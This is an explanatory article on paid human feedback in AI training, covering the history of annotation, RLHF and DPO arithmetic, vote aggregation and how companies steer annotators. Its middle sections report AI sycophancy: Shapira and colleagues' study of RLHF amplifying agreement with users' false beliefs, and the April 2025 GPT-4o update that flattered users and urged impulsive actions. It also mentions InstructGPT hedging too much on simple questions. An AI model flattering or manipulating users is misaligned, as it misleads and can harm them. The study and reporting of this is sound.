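# Human feedback as labour in training AI systems, and whether it counts as participation

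## What is human feedback work, and where did it come from?

Human feedback work is the paid work of judging, correcting and writing the material from which an AI system learns how to behave. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes them fluent but not useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI model at this stage of training. When asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, which was a plausible continuation of the text. Companies therefore pay people to write examples of good answers and to choose the better of a model's own attempts.

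An annotator is a person who attaches a label, rating, ranking, correction or other judgement to a piece of data. Companies also call annotators labellers, raters or crowdworkers in their papers. Annotation is one part of data work, which also includes producing, checking and moderating data. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists surveys, content moderation and government jobs alongside AI training on the platform, where she once worked full time.

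### The tasks

Labelling is the oldest of them. For ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs arranged by the noun they illustrate, workers saw a batch of candidate pictures with a definition, such as that of a Burmese cat, and marked the pictures that contained one. Because workers make mistakes and disagree, the researchers had several vote on each picture. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, found that some categories needed more votes than others, perhaps five for a Burmese cat and far fewer for a cat. They divided harder jobs into smaller tasks. To record where objects were in a photograph, one worker drew a box around one object, another checked the box, and a third looked for objects that still had no box.

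Writing example answers is more demanding. OpenAI's labellers received a prompt such as "Write a story about a wise frog" and wrote the reply they thought the model should give. They also wrote many of the earliest prompts, because customers had not yet sent enough requests of that kind.

In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two answers to one prompt and says which is better. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by showing annotators four to nine answers at once and asking them to rank them, which gives a comparison for every pair (36 for nine answers). Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe two other formats, a yes or no and a written comment. They also reproduce a ChatGPT screen that prompts an ordinary user to choose the better of two replies, which is the same task without pay.

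Labellers often flag harmful text alongside their other tasks. OpenAI's labellers recorded whether each output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or gave harmful advice. The researchers had earlier asked more broadly whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because answering it took too much guesswork about where the text would end up. For some workers, flagging is the whole job. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, cites a *Time* investigation into the Kenyan workers who helped to train ChatGPT's toxicity filters.

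Another form of feedback is the rubric, a written list of criteria for grading answers to a task. Professionals in the field often write these. A paediatric nurse, for instance, might write that a good answer about a toddler's fever asks how old the child is and names the symptoms that need a doctor the same day. A person or another model can then check any number of answers against the rubric. In older experiments, the researchers wrote the criteria themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, told their contractors to prefer the video clip in which a one-legged virtual robot moved further to the right, and to settle near-ties by the height of its centre.

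### From judgement to model

Developers use comparisons and ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the simplest form of RLHF into four steps. First, annotators judge a set of model outputs against some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several people judged the same output, the developer aggregates their judgments, for example by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the judgments to train a reward model, which predicts the score people would give to any output, including outputs nobody has read. Fourth, the developer tunes the language model to be more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

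The reward model saves human time. Reinforcement learning is trial and error on a huge scale, and Christiano and colleagues thought it would be far too expensive to have a person score every attempt. With a reward model providing the scores instead, their human judges gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. A fairly small number of judgements therefore guides a very large amount of training, through a statistical formula that turns choices into scores.

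Feedback is not always aggregated across people. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the reward model was trained on a single person's choice in each of those cases.

### Who hires whom

An AI developer usually reaches annotators through an intermediary. This may be an outsourcing firm that recruits and pays the workers, or an online platform where the developer posts tasks for workers to pick up. For InstructGPT, the family of models that Ouyang and colleagues trained, OpenAI found about 40 contractors through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

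Amazon Mechanical Turk was for two decades the best-known of the platforms, and its *FAQs* offered businesses "a diverse, on-demand, scalable workforce". Clients and workers needed to know little about each other. The client, or "requester", set the price, the time limit and the number of workers per task, and could write a program that posted jobs and collected the answers with no human contact, while the worker saw a task and a fee. Sarkar notes that requesters could also reject finished work and refuse to pay for it, and that workers had little room to appeal.

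OpenAI's researchers had closer contact with their labellers. They trained them for the project, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and kept the team small partly to make such conversation easy. But the labellers could not see where a given answer would appear, and they had to infer what the customer who submitted each prompt had wanted. The contractors in the 2017 experiments knew they were giving feedback to an AI, and the researchers asked those judging Atari games to play for five minutes first. The contractors who judged the virtual robots were unfamiliar with the algorithm they were training.

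Users of the finished chatbot know the least. Lodoen and Orchard point out that users cannot find out who the annotators were or what biases they might have had. Some of this ignorance can be avoided even when a developer hires through intermediaries, as OpenAI did while still working closely with its labellers during the project. How much people know depends largely on what the developer chooses to share.

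### From Mechanical Turk to InstructGPT

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 and named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Jeff Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). It paid people a few cents per task for work that computers could not do. At one point, more than 500,000 workers had signed up, according to Kauffman. Krista Pawloski, who wrote In These Times' *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race* (2026), took her first job there in 2008, while on maternity leave.

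ImageNet showed researchers what such a workforce could do. According to *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), the project began with undergraduates, but the team calculated that one person checking two pictures a second would need about 19 years to cover 40,000 categories, with 10,000 candidate pictures each and three checks per picture. The team then considered having algorithms help, but a dataset made by machines could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. It turned next to Mechanical Turk, where some 49,000 workers from 167 countries sorted the pictures between 2007 and 2010. In the annual contest that used the collection, classification error fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, as neural networks came back into favour.

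Social scientists, meanwhile, were studying the people who did this work. Lilly Irani wrote about Mechanical Turk and its workers in the early 2010s. In 2019 the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri published *Ghost Work*, whose title became a common name for hidden online labour. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) places the labelling of ImageNet in that category.

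ImageNet's workers judged photographs, whereas Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, had people judge the behaviour of the AI system itself. Earlier researchers had tried this mostly on simpler problems. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. On eight simulated robot tasks, the system nearly matched the results of ordinary training with a programmed score after 700 comparisons. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, at 5,500 comparisons each, and on one of them, Qbert, the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The experiment's showpiece was a virtual robot that learned to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to capture in a programmed score. The training took less than an hour and used 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves.

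Researchers next applied the method to text, starting with narrow tasks such as summarising. InstructGPT extended it in 2022 to the wide range of requests from OpenAI's customers. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Labellers who had produced none of the training data favoured it at about the same rate, so the preference was not limited to the people whose judgements had trained it. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and Google and Anthropic also adopted RLHF for their chatbots. Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, after rivals such as Scale AI had drawn workers away.

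### Why scholars call it labour

The field's terms tend to obscure the fact that annotation is work. Russakovsky and colleagues call the people who labelled ImageNet "users", and "feedback" is something customers leave. But annotators are paid, they follow instructions, and the product depends on what they do. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that giving preferences "as a paid job" was one influence on what their labellers preferred. Christiano and colleagues estimated that about five hours of judging for an Atari game would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

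Sarkar makes a larger claim about credit. He argues that ordinary software involves a toolmaker and a user, whereas an AI system also involves a data labeller, whose judgements the system replays. He quotes the founder of Infolks, an Indian labelling company, who compares annotators to the labourers on a skyscraper, who are content with their pay while the engineer gets the credit. Sarkar replies that labels are not an interchangeable input like electricity, because workers make them for a particular system and with deliberate thought. That reply is strongest for written answers and rubrics, and weaker for the Burmese cat labels, because the researchers designed the voting so that no single worker's judgement would matter much.

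Credit has been uneven. Li and Deng close their slides by thanking 34 contributors, friends and advisers by name, then give one line to "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". Christiano and colleagues, who had far fewer people to thank, named four of their contractors. Sarkar suspects that companies keep such work out of sight for commercial reasons, because when the workers are hidden, the product seems magical to customers and investors think it will be easy to expand. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, adds that not mentioning the workers also hides the hateful material they must read and the conditions in which they read it. Both are outsiders inferring a motive, and OpenAI did describe its labellers in some detail in the InstructGPT paper.

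People disagree about whether workers who change a model one judgement at a time are taking part in decisions about the model. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, describe ImageNet's labellers as already participating in machine learning, through what they call "participation as work". They also warn against "participation-washing", which means presenting work or token consultation as a real say in decisions.

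## How does a worker's choice between two answers change a model?

One prompt in a public dataset of human preferences asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One model answers in 356 words with a numbered list of factors, while another answers in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better, and *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the pair to illustrate how people differ over length. When an annotator picks the longer answer, the choice first changes a score, which is then used to change the chatbot.

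By this point the chatbot has already learned from example answers. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) explains that this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, repeats the earlier next-word training on a smaller and better set of texts. The earlier training raised the probability of "jumps" after "The quick brown fox", and fine-tuning likewise raises the probability of each word of a good answer after a question. But good answers take a long time to write, and Patel points out that people find it much easier to pick the best of several, so developers move on to comparisons.

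### From choices to scores

Most developers turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the gap stays the same.

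The reward model has to learn these scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual design, which is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts this copy to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = − average of log σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

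If the two scores are equal, a comparison adds 0.69 to the total before averaging. If the chosen answer is already 2 points ahead, it adds only 0.13, and if the chosen answer is 2 points behind, it adds 2.13. A surprising choice therefore changes the reward model much more than one the model already predicted, which hardly changes it. Because the same internal numbers produce every answer's score, a choice can also change the scores of unrelated answers. For example, a vote for the long necklace answer can raise the score of a long answer about regional hot pots.

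When annotators disagree, their choices push the gap between the two answers' scores in opposite directions, and it settles where the predicted probability matches the share of votes. Suppose 60% of annotators choose A. The loss is smallest when σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, which makes the gap ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that under ideal conditions the fitted scores recover the true preferences exactly. The 40% who chose B are therefore still fully represented at this stage, because the gap would be larger without their votes.

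### From scores to behaviour

The second stage tunes the chatbot itself to earn high scores from the reward model. The aim is to maximise

average r(answer) − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero if they have not moved at all. The number β sets the price of moving. (Some papers use β for the inverse, so that a large β means a weak penalty.)

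Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for a penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the chatbot may give the same high-scoring answer every time. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the second reason with a vote of 51% to 49%. The majority's answer scores slightly higher, so a model that maximises the score alone will always give it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the outcome as high reward with low diversity.

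With the penalty in place, the best possible solution has a simple form. The tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). For two answers, this becomes

tuned odds of A = starting odds of A × (annotators' odds of A)^(1/β)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two stages. Rafailov and colleagues ran the solution backwards. If the tuned model is the best response to some set of scores, its probabilities reveal those scores: r equals β log(p/p₀), where p is the tuned probability of an answer and p₀ its starting probability, plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term is very expensive to calculate, because it involves a sum over all possible answers. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

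loss = − average of log σ(β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)])

Training on this loss makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it changes the model most when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The annotator's choice now affects the chatbot directly. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that it did at least as well as the two-stage method at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO training as simpler and more stable. Xiao and colleagues cite later studies in which DPO did worse, possibly because it learns from a fixed set of old answers while the two-stage method keeps scoring new ones. In theory both methods have the same optimum, so the arithmetic that follows applies to either. It also applies when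 an AI model makes the judgements instead of people.

### What happens to a 60/40 split

Suppose the starting model gives the long and short answers half the time each. Its odds are 1, so the tuned odds of A are 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the odds are 1.5, and the tuned model gives A 60% of the time, as often as annotators chose it. At β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the tuned model gives A about 98% of the time. The table shows how often the tuned model gives the majority's answer for this split and two others.

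| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.4 / 47.6 | 52.4% | 55% | 72% |
| 60 / 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70 / 30 | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

These values of β are illustrative. Xiao and colleagues used all three in their experiments, but the effect of a given β in a commercial model also depends on the scale of the scores and when the developer stops training. They also caution that real reward models often fit their training data too closely. In that case, β may partly correct badly scaled scores, and its distorting effect would be fairly small.

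The result also depends on the starting model. If it gives A only one time in ten, a 60/40 vote raises that to 14% at β = 1 and to about 86% at β = 0.1. Starting points this uneven are common. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B, a small open model, the model usually gave one answer nearly all of the probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra word makes a particular answer less probable. Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with one that rewards variety. On their measure of mismatch between the chatbot and its reward model, this did 29% better than standard RLHF for Llama-2-7B and 41% better for a smaller model.

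The first row of the table shows how a slight shared preference can become a strong habit. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the experiment behind the 52.4%, in which people favoured texts containing words that chatbots overuse. A lean of 2.4 points is too small to notice in one annotator's choices, but a chatbot that picks the same wording 72% of the time across millions of conversations has a recognisable style.

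Flattery can grow in the same way. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and divide the answers into those that agree and those that correct the mistake. Under light tuning, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. This difference in scores comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Agreeing answers can get more votes overall and still score lower on average, because a few comparisons they lose overwhelmingly can outweigh many they win narrowly. A model that almost never agreed with the mistake before tuning will change little.

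To see how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Increasing the number of answers to choose from made agreement more common among the chosen answers on the prompts where it had the higher average score, and correction more common on the rest. Stronger optimisation therefore increased flattery only where the scores already favoured it, and on most of these prompts they favoured correction.

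### Averaging, voting and keeping disagreement

A model that strongly favours the majority's answer rarely gives the minority's. In the 60/40 example at β = 0.1, the model gives the answer preferred by 40% of annotators less than 2% of the time. How badly a minority fares also depends on how the developer handles conflicting labels before training.

One option is to average, by training on every label separately or on the percentage of votes. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the Bradley-Terry method then gives the same ranking as the Borda count, an old voting rule that ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and 60% of annotators rank the three A, B, C while 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each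 rival with 60% of the vote, for an average of 60%. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so B scores highest. Averaging therefore favours the answer that few people mind, and critics of the Borda count object that this rewards blandness.

Majority voting gives the opposite result. The developer records only the winner of each pair, and A comes first because it wins both of its contests. With just two answers, the developer labels a 60/40 split "A is better", exactly as if everyone had agreed. The fitted gap then keeps widening until training ends instead of settling at 0.41, and the chatbot can end up giving A almost every time, even at β = 1. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent systems take a majority vote first and treat the rest of the information as noise.

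That treatment is sometimes justified. Coyne argues that a yes-or-no label can suit a factual question, because a majority of reasonably reliable judges is more likely to be right than any one of them. It also suits a task in which annotators stand in for the designers, who have one set of preferences to copy. But if the designers want to know what a community finds offensive, they are measuring how opinion divides, and a percentage serves them better. Where only one person labels each comparison, as in most of the InstructGPT data, there are no votes to combine, and any averaging happens inside the reward model, across similar prompts that different people judged.

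Averaging does not guarantee a minority its proportional share either. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a proposal for deciding whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It represents each person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the outcome, such as the ages of the people at risk, and averages the lists. In their model, a majority and a minority each have uniform preferences, and everyone reports them honestly. Their geometric analysis implies that if the two groups agree on half of all choices, a minority of 30% gets its way in about 26% of the disputed cases. Its share falls as the groups disagree more, to about 13% if they agree on only a sixth of choices. Chatbot training averages preferences less directly, so these figures do not apply to it, but they show that a minority can lose influence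 during aggregation, before any tuning.

Preserving disagreement between raters requires more than one number per answer. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both an answer's average rating and how widely ratings would spread around it. The developer must still decide what to do with a divisive pair, and could leave it out of training or teach the chatbot to ask what the user wants. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues discuss, drops scores and looks for a chatbot whose answers no rival could beat in a majority of comparisons. If one answer beats all the others, however narrowly, the basic version of this method gives that answer every time, so the 40% would do no better than under a majority vote.

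### Can one reward model represent conflicting groups?

A single reward model can represent conflicting preferences about any one pair of answers, since a gap of 0.41 between their scores accurately records a 60/40 split. The common criticism of RLHF that a single reward model cannot represent such conflict is therefore too strong when applied to one pair. Xiao and colleagues show that minority views can vanish during tuning even when the reward model is perfect.

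But the gap contains no information about who chose B or how much they cared. Halpern and colleagues point out that a population splits evenly both when nobody minds either way and when its two halves have strong, opposite preferences. One comparison per annotator cannot distinguish these cases, but two per annotator can under some assumptions.

Some patterns of preference do not fit on a single scale. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of people then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. By symmetry, the reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair. Halpern and colleagues also describe a proof that some simple reward models can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees which is better, because the same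 few adjustable weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues tested reward models using two datasets: MultiPref, with four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2, with three to five for each of 12,000. Annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the causes were matters of taste or interpretation, such as length, layout or an ambiguous request. A minority involved errors in the answers.

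If a reward model's scores reflected these divisions, the gap between the two answers' scores would be smaller on divisive pairs than on pairs where people agreed. Zhang and colleagues measured how well this gap separated the two kinds of pair, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not help. The models that predicted a spread of ratings scored between 0.58 and 0.65, and the best of them were about as good as the standard models at picking the answer annotators preferred.

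The criticism is therefore more accurate about the reward models people build than about what is mathematically possible. A single score can record a split vote, but the standard models did not learn to do so for pairs they had not seen. The improved models recovered some of the missing information, although 0.65 is still far from reliable. The experiment also studied individuals who disagreed, mostly over style, rather than social groups with opposed values. For such groups, a better reward model would solve only part of the problem, because an option with 40% of the vote can still end up as 2% of the answers if the penalty in the tuning stage is weak.

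### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of feedback going wrong in a product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

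The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI said that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour more agreeable answers. It had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' ratings probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had more simply blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

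The customers who gave these ratings were unpaid and untrained, and they were judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement encourages flattery, because someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer the answer that shares it. They conjecture that a model trained this way becomes more sycophantic than one trained on the judgements of annotators who rate replies to other people's prompts. OpenAI's account is consistent with this conjecture but doesn't prove it. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish the weight it gave to the ratings or a test of the update without them.

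The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' preference for agreement could raise the model's scores in both training and testing. None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it seemed to like it. The company later wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

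## Whose judgement does an annotation record, the worker's or the company's?

Paid annotators, unlike ChatGPT users giving a thumbs-up, work to written instructions, and a change in the instructions can change the label. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI collected training data for InstructGPT, they told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A labeller who worked on both could have preferred a useful but slightly risky answer at first and rejected it a few months later without changing her own mind about it.

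Her labels would have recorded the company's priorities as well as her own reading of the answers. How much of each goes into a label depends on whom the company hires, what it tells them and how it checks their work.

### Tests, guidelines and gold labels

Suppose a chatbot writes a joke for a wedding speech about how much the groom's Irish relatives drink, and a company wants annotators to say whether the joke is offensive. The company can first test applicants by asking them to label jokes that its researchers have already labelled, and hire those whose answers match. It then gives them guidelines with a definition of "offensive", worked examples and instructions for borderline cases.

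Once the work starts, the company can check it against gold labels, which are answers researchers fixed in advance for a small set of items. It can also give some items to several people and measure how often they agree (inter-annotator agreement). It may then remove people who score badly. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical analysis of the method, lists agreement with other annotators and with experts as the two standard screening criteria. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that such checks give labellers an incentive to match the gold labels and novices an incentive to match more experienced colleagues.

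A good score does not prove that a label is right. Gold labels measure agreement with whoever wrote them, and twenty people who follow the same mistaken guideline will agree with each other very well. Raw agreement also looks more impressive than it is, because two people who toss coins over two answers will agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

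If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, an observed figure of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between coin-tossing and perfect agreement.

### OpenAI's labellers and Anthropic's crowdworkers

To choose annotators for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had applicants flag sensitive text and rank model answers, then compared the results with their own labels. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored the replies out of seven. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement and a score of six. OpenAI also asked applicants for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, because it wanted a team that could collectively recognise such speech in many areas but could not legally hire people by demographic group. The researchers made the final choice subjectively.

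The 75% cutoff was fairly demanding, since the researchers on an earlier project about summaries had agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Once hired, the InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI had not screened agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore did not make the labellers agree with each other more, although it may have brought them closer to the researchers, which is what it tested for.

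OpenAI settled many specific points in its guidelines. A good answer should not assume that "football" means the American game, and it should correct the premise if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Where the criteria conflicted, OpenAI told labellers to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and otherwise to use their best judgement. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. They acknowledge that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to those of the labellers and OpenAI's customers.

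Anthropic gave its workers more freedom. They chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful of two replies or, in a separate task, the more harmful one. Bai and colleagues mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would be good judges, so they spot-checked the writing of about 20 prolific workers, who had produced some 80% of the data. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement. They later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

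If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of about 0.26, against 0.45 for OpenAI's labellers. The comparison is loose because Anthropic measured agreement with researchers and OpenAI measured agreement between labellers. Anthropic also tried having workers review each other's choices, and found that people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A stricter filter on agreement might have removed some of the workers whose conversations the researchers valued most.

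Anthropic's workers were not entirely free to use their own judgement, however. Its longer instructions included examples that had already been marked. In one, "$317" is a terrible response to a user who asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, because the model has no access to the price. In another, a reply is dishonest because it mentions the assistant's son Cody, an expert on animals. The researchers also discussed hard cases with their regular workers on Slack, a messaging service, and left out comparisons in which a worker had expressed only the weakest available preference. The workers did not always follow the instructions, though. They were told to distrust web links but still often preferred replies with links that did not work.

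Both accounts date from 2022, and developers have since published less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no further information from OpenAI about how it hired and prepared annotators for GPT-4 or later work. Coyne wrote in 2026 that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. The company annotation pipelines he classifies all come from papers published between 2019 and 2022. The most detailed evidence on how AI companies direct their annotators is therefore about models that those companies replaced long ago.

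### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for annotators. In the first, which he calls extension, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. If the designers think the wedding joke is harmless and an annotator marks it offensive, the annotator has made a mistake, and the designers have no reason to keep the label.

Annotators can also give designers evidence about something they do not already know, such as the correct dose of a medicine or what a community thinks. Coyne treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards. On that view, designers who threw out an inconvenient label would be ignoring evidence about those standards, although they could still decide what the chatbot should do.

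If annotators have authority, the designers have a reason to follow their decision because of who the annotators are, even when the designers think the decision is wrong. Coyne does not think a lone annotator has this authority, but he thinks a random and representative group of the public might, provided the company has agreed to accept its decisions. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

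For the joke, the roles lead to quite different procedures.

| | Extension | Evidence of community views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People who judge jokes as the designers would | A sample of the community, or people who know its views well | A random, representative group of the public |
| Instructions | "Does this joke fit company policy?" | "Would the community find this joke offensive?" | "Should the chatbot be able to tell this joke?" |
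| Validation | Gold labels and agreement between annotators | Neither, since disagreement is part of the finding | Neither, since the group sets the standard |
| Aggregation | A majority vote is usually enough | The percentage who find it offensive | Majority rule by default, perhaps with extra weight for minorities |

An instruction that only asks whether the joke is offensive fits every column. Coyne sees the same problem in InstructGPT, where labellers had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but were not told whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. He suspects that vague instructions partly explain why annotators so often disagree. All 19 labellers who answered OpenAI's anonymous survey said the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but they may still have understood those instructions differently from one another.

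Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because of its agreement tests and the way its researchers described their aims. He classes Anthropic's study as evidence because it relied on the workers' own understanding. He finds minor inconsistencies in both. OpenAI's question about cultural groups makes more sense if the labellers were supplying evidence, and Anthropic's discussions with workers on Slack made the judgements it was collecting less independent. He worries more about a company that advertises its annotators' independence while continuing to steer them, because it could appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs that it still largely controls.

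Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over an AI system's designers, even though the designers set up the process and the annotators answer to them. Organisations can delegate power to roles they have created, including power over themselves. Governments, for example, set up independent agencies to supervise the government itself. An AI company could likewise choose the question and the voting rule, then accept the result without interfering.

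This reply shows that annotators could have authority, but only if the company gives up some of its usual controls. An agency would not be very independent if the government could dismiss its members after an unwelcome ruling. Coyne himself says that companies undermine the independence that authority requires when they select annotators for agreement, train them on worked examples or overrule them. OpenAI selected for agreement, and Anthropic drew most of its data from a small and far from representative group it had picked for their writing. Even one of his clearest examples of authority, a 2022 research method called jury learning, lets the developer decide which groups of annotators sit on the "jury" and in what proportions.

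### Categories that come from the client

Published methods describe what researchers intended, which may differ from what happens in an annotation office. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two outsourcing firms, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and interviewed 24 annotators, managers and engineers.

One client of the Sofia firm wanted labels for a facial recognition system. It emailed instructions to sort every face by sex, age band and ethnicity. The seven ethnicities were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. Almost all of the firm's workers were refugees from the Middle East, for which the list had no separate category. The researchers could not see how anyone could assign such labels reliably, or tell from a photograph whether a woman was over 65. Their questions surprised Ali, who managed the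 project. "Everything is clear!" he said, and none of the annotators had asked him about it.

When annotators in Buenos Aires were unsure of a label, the question went up through a reviewer, a team leader and the quality department to the client, who made the final decision. Staff at both firms defined quality as doing what the client expected. Elisabeth, a reviewer, said she had been certain of her interpretation on one project until the client rejected it, and she then concluded that she "had been wrong all along".

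On another project, a potential client asked the Buenos Aires firm to count and classify vehicles at a petrol station, and let the team devise the categories. The workers began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks as they watched the footage. They still spent much of their effort guessing what the client would want, understandably, since the job was a trial for a contract. Elisabeth said they were not used to such ambiguity.

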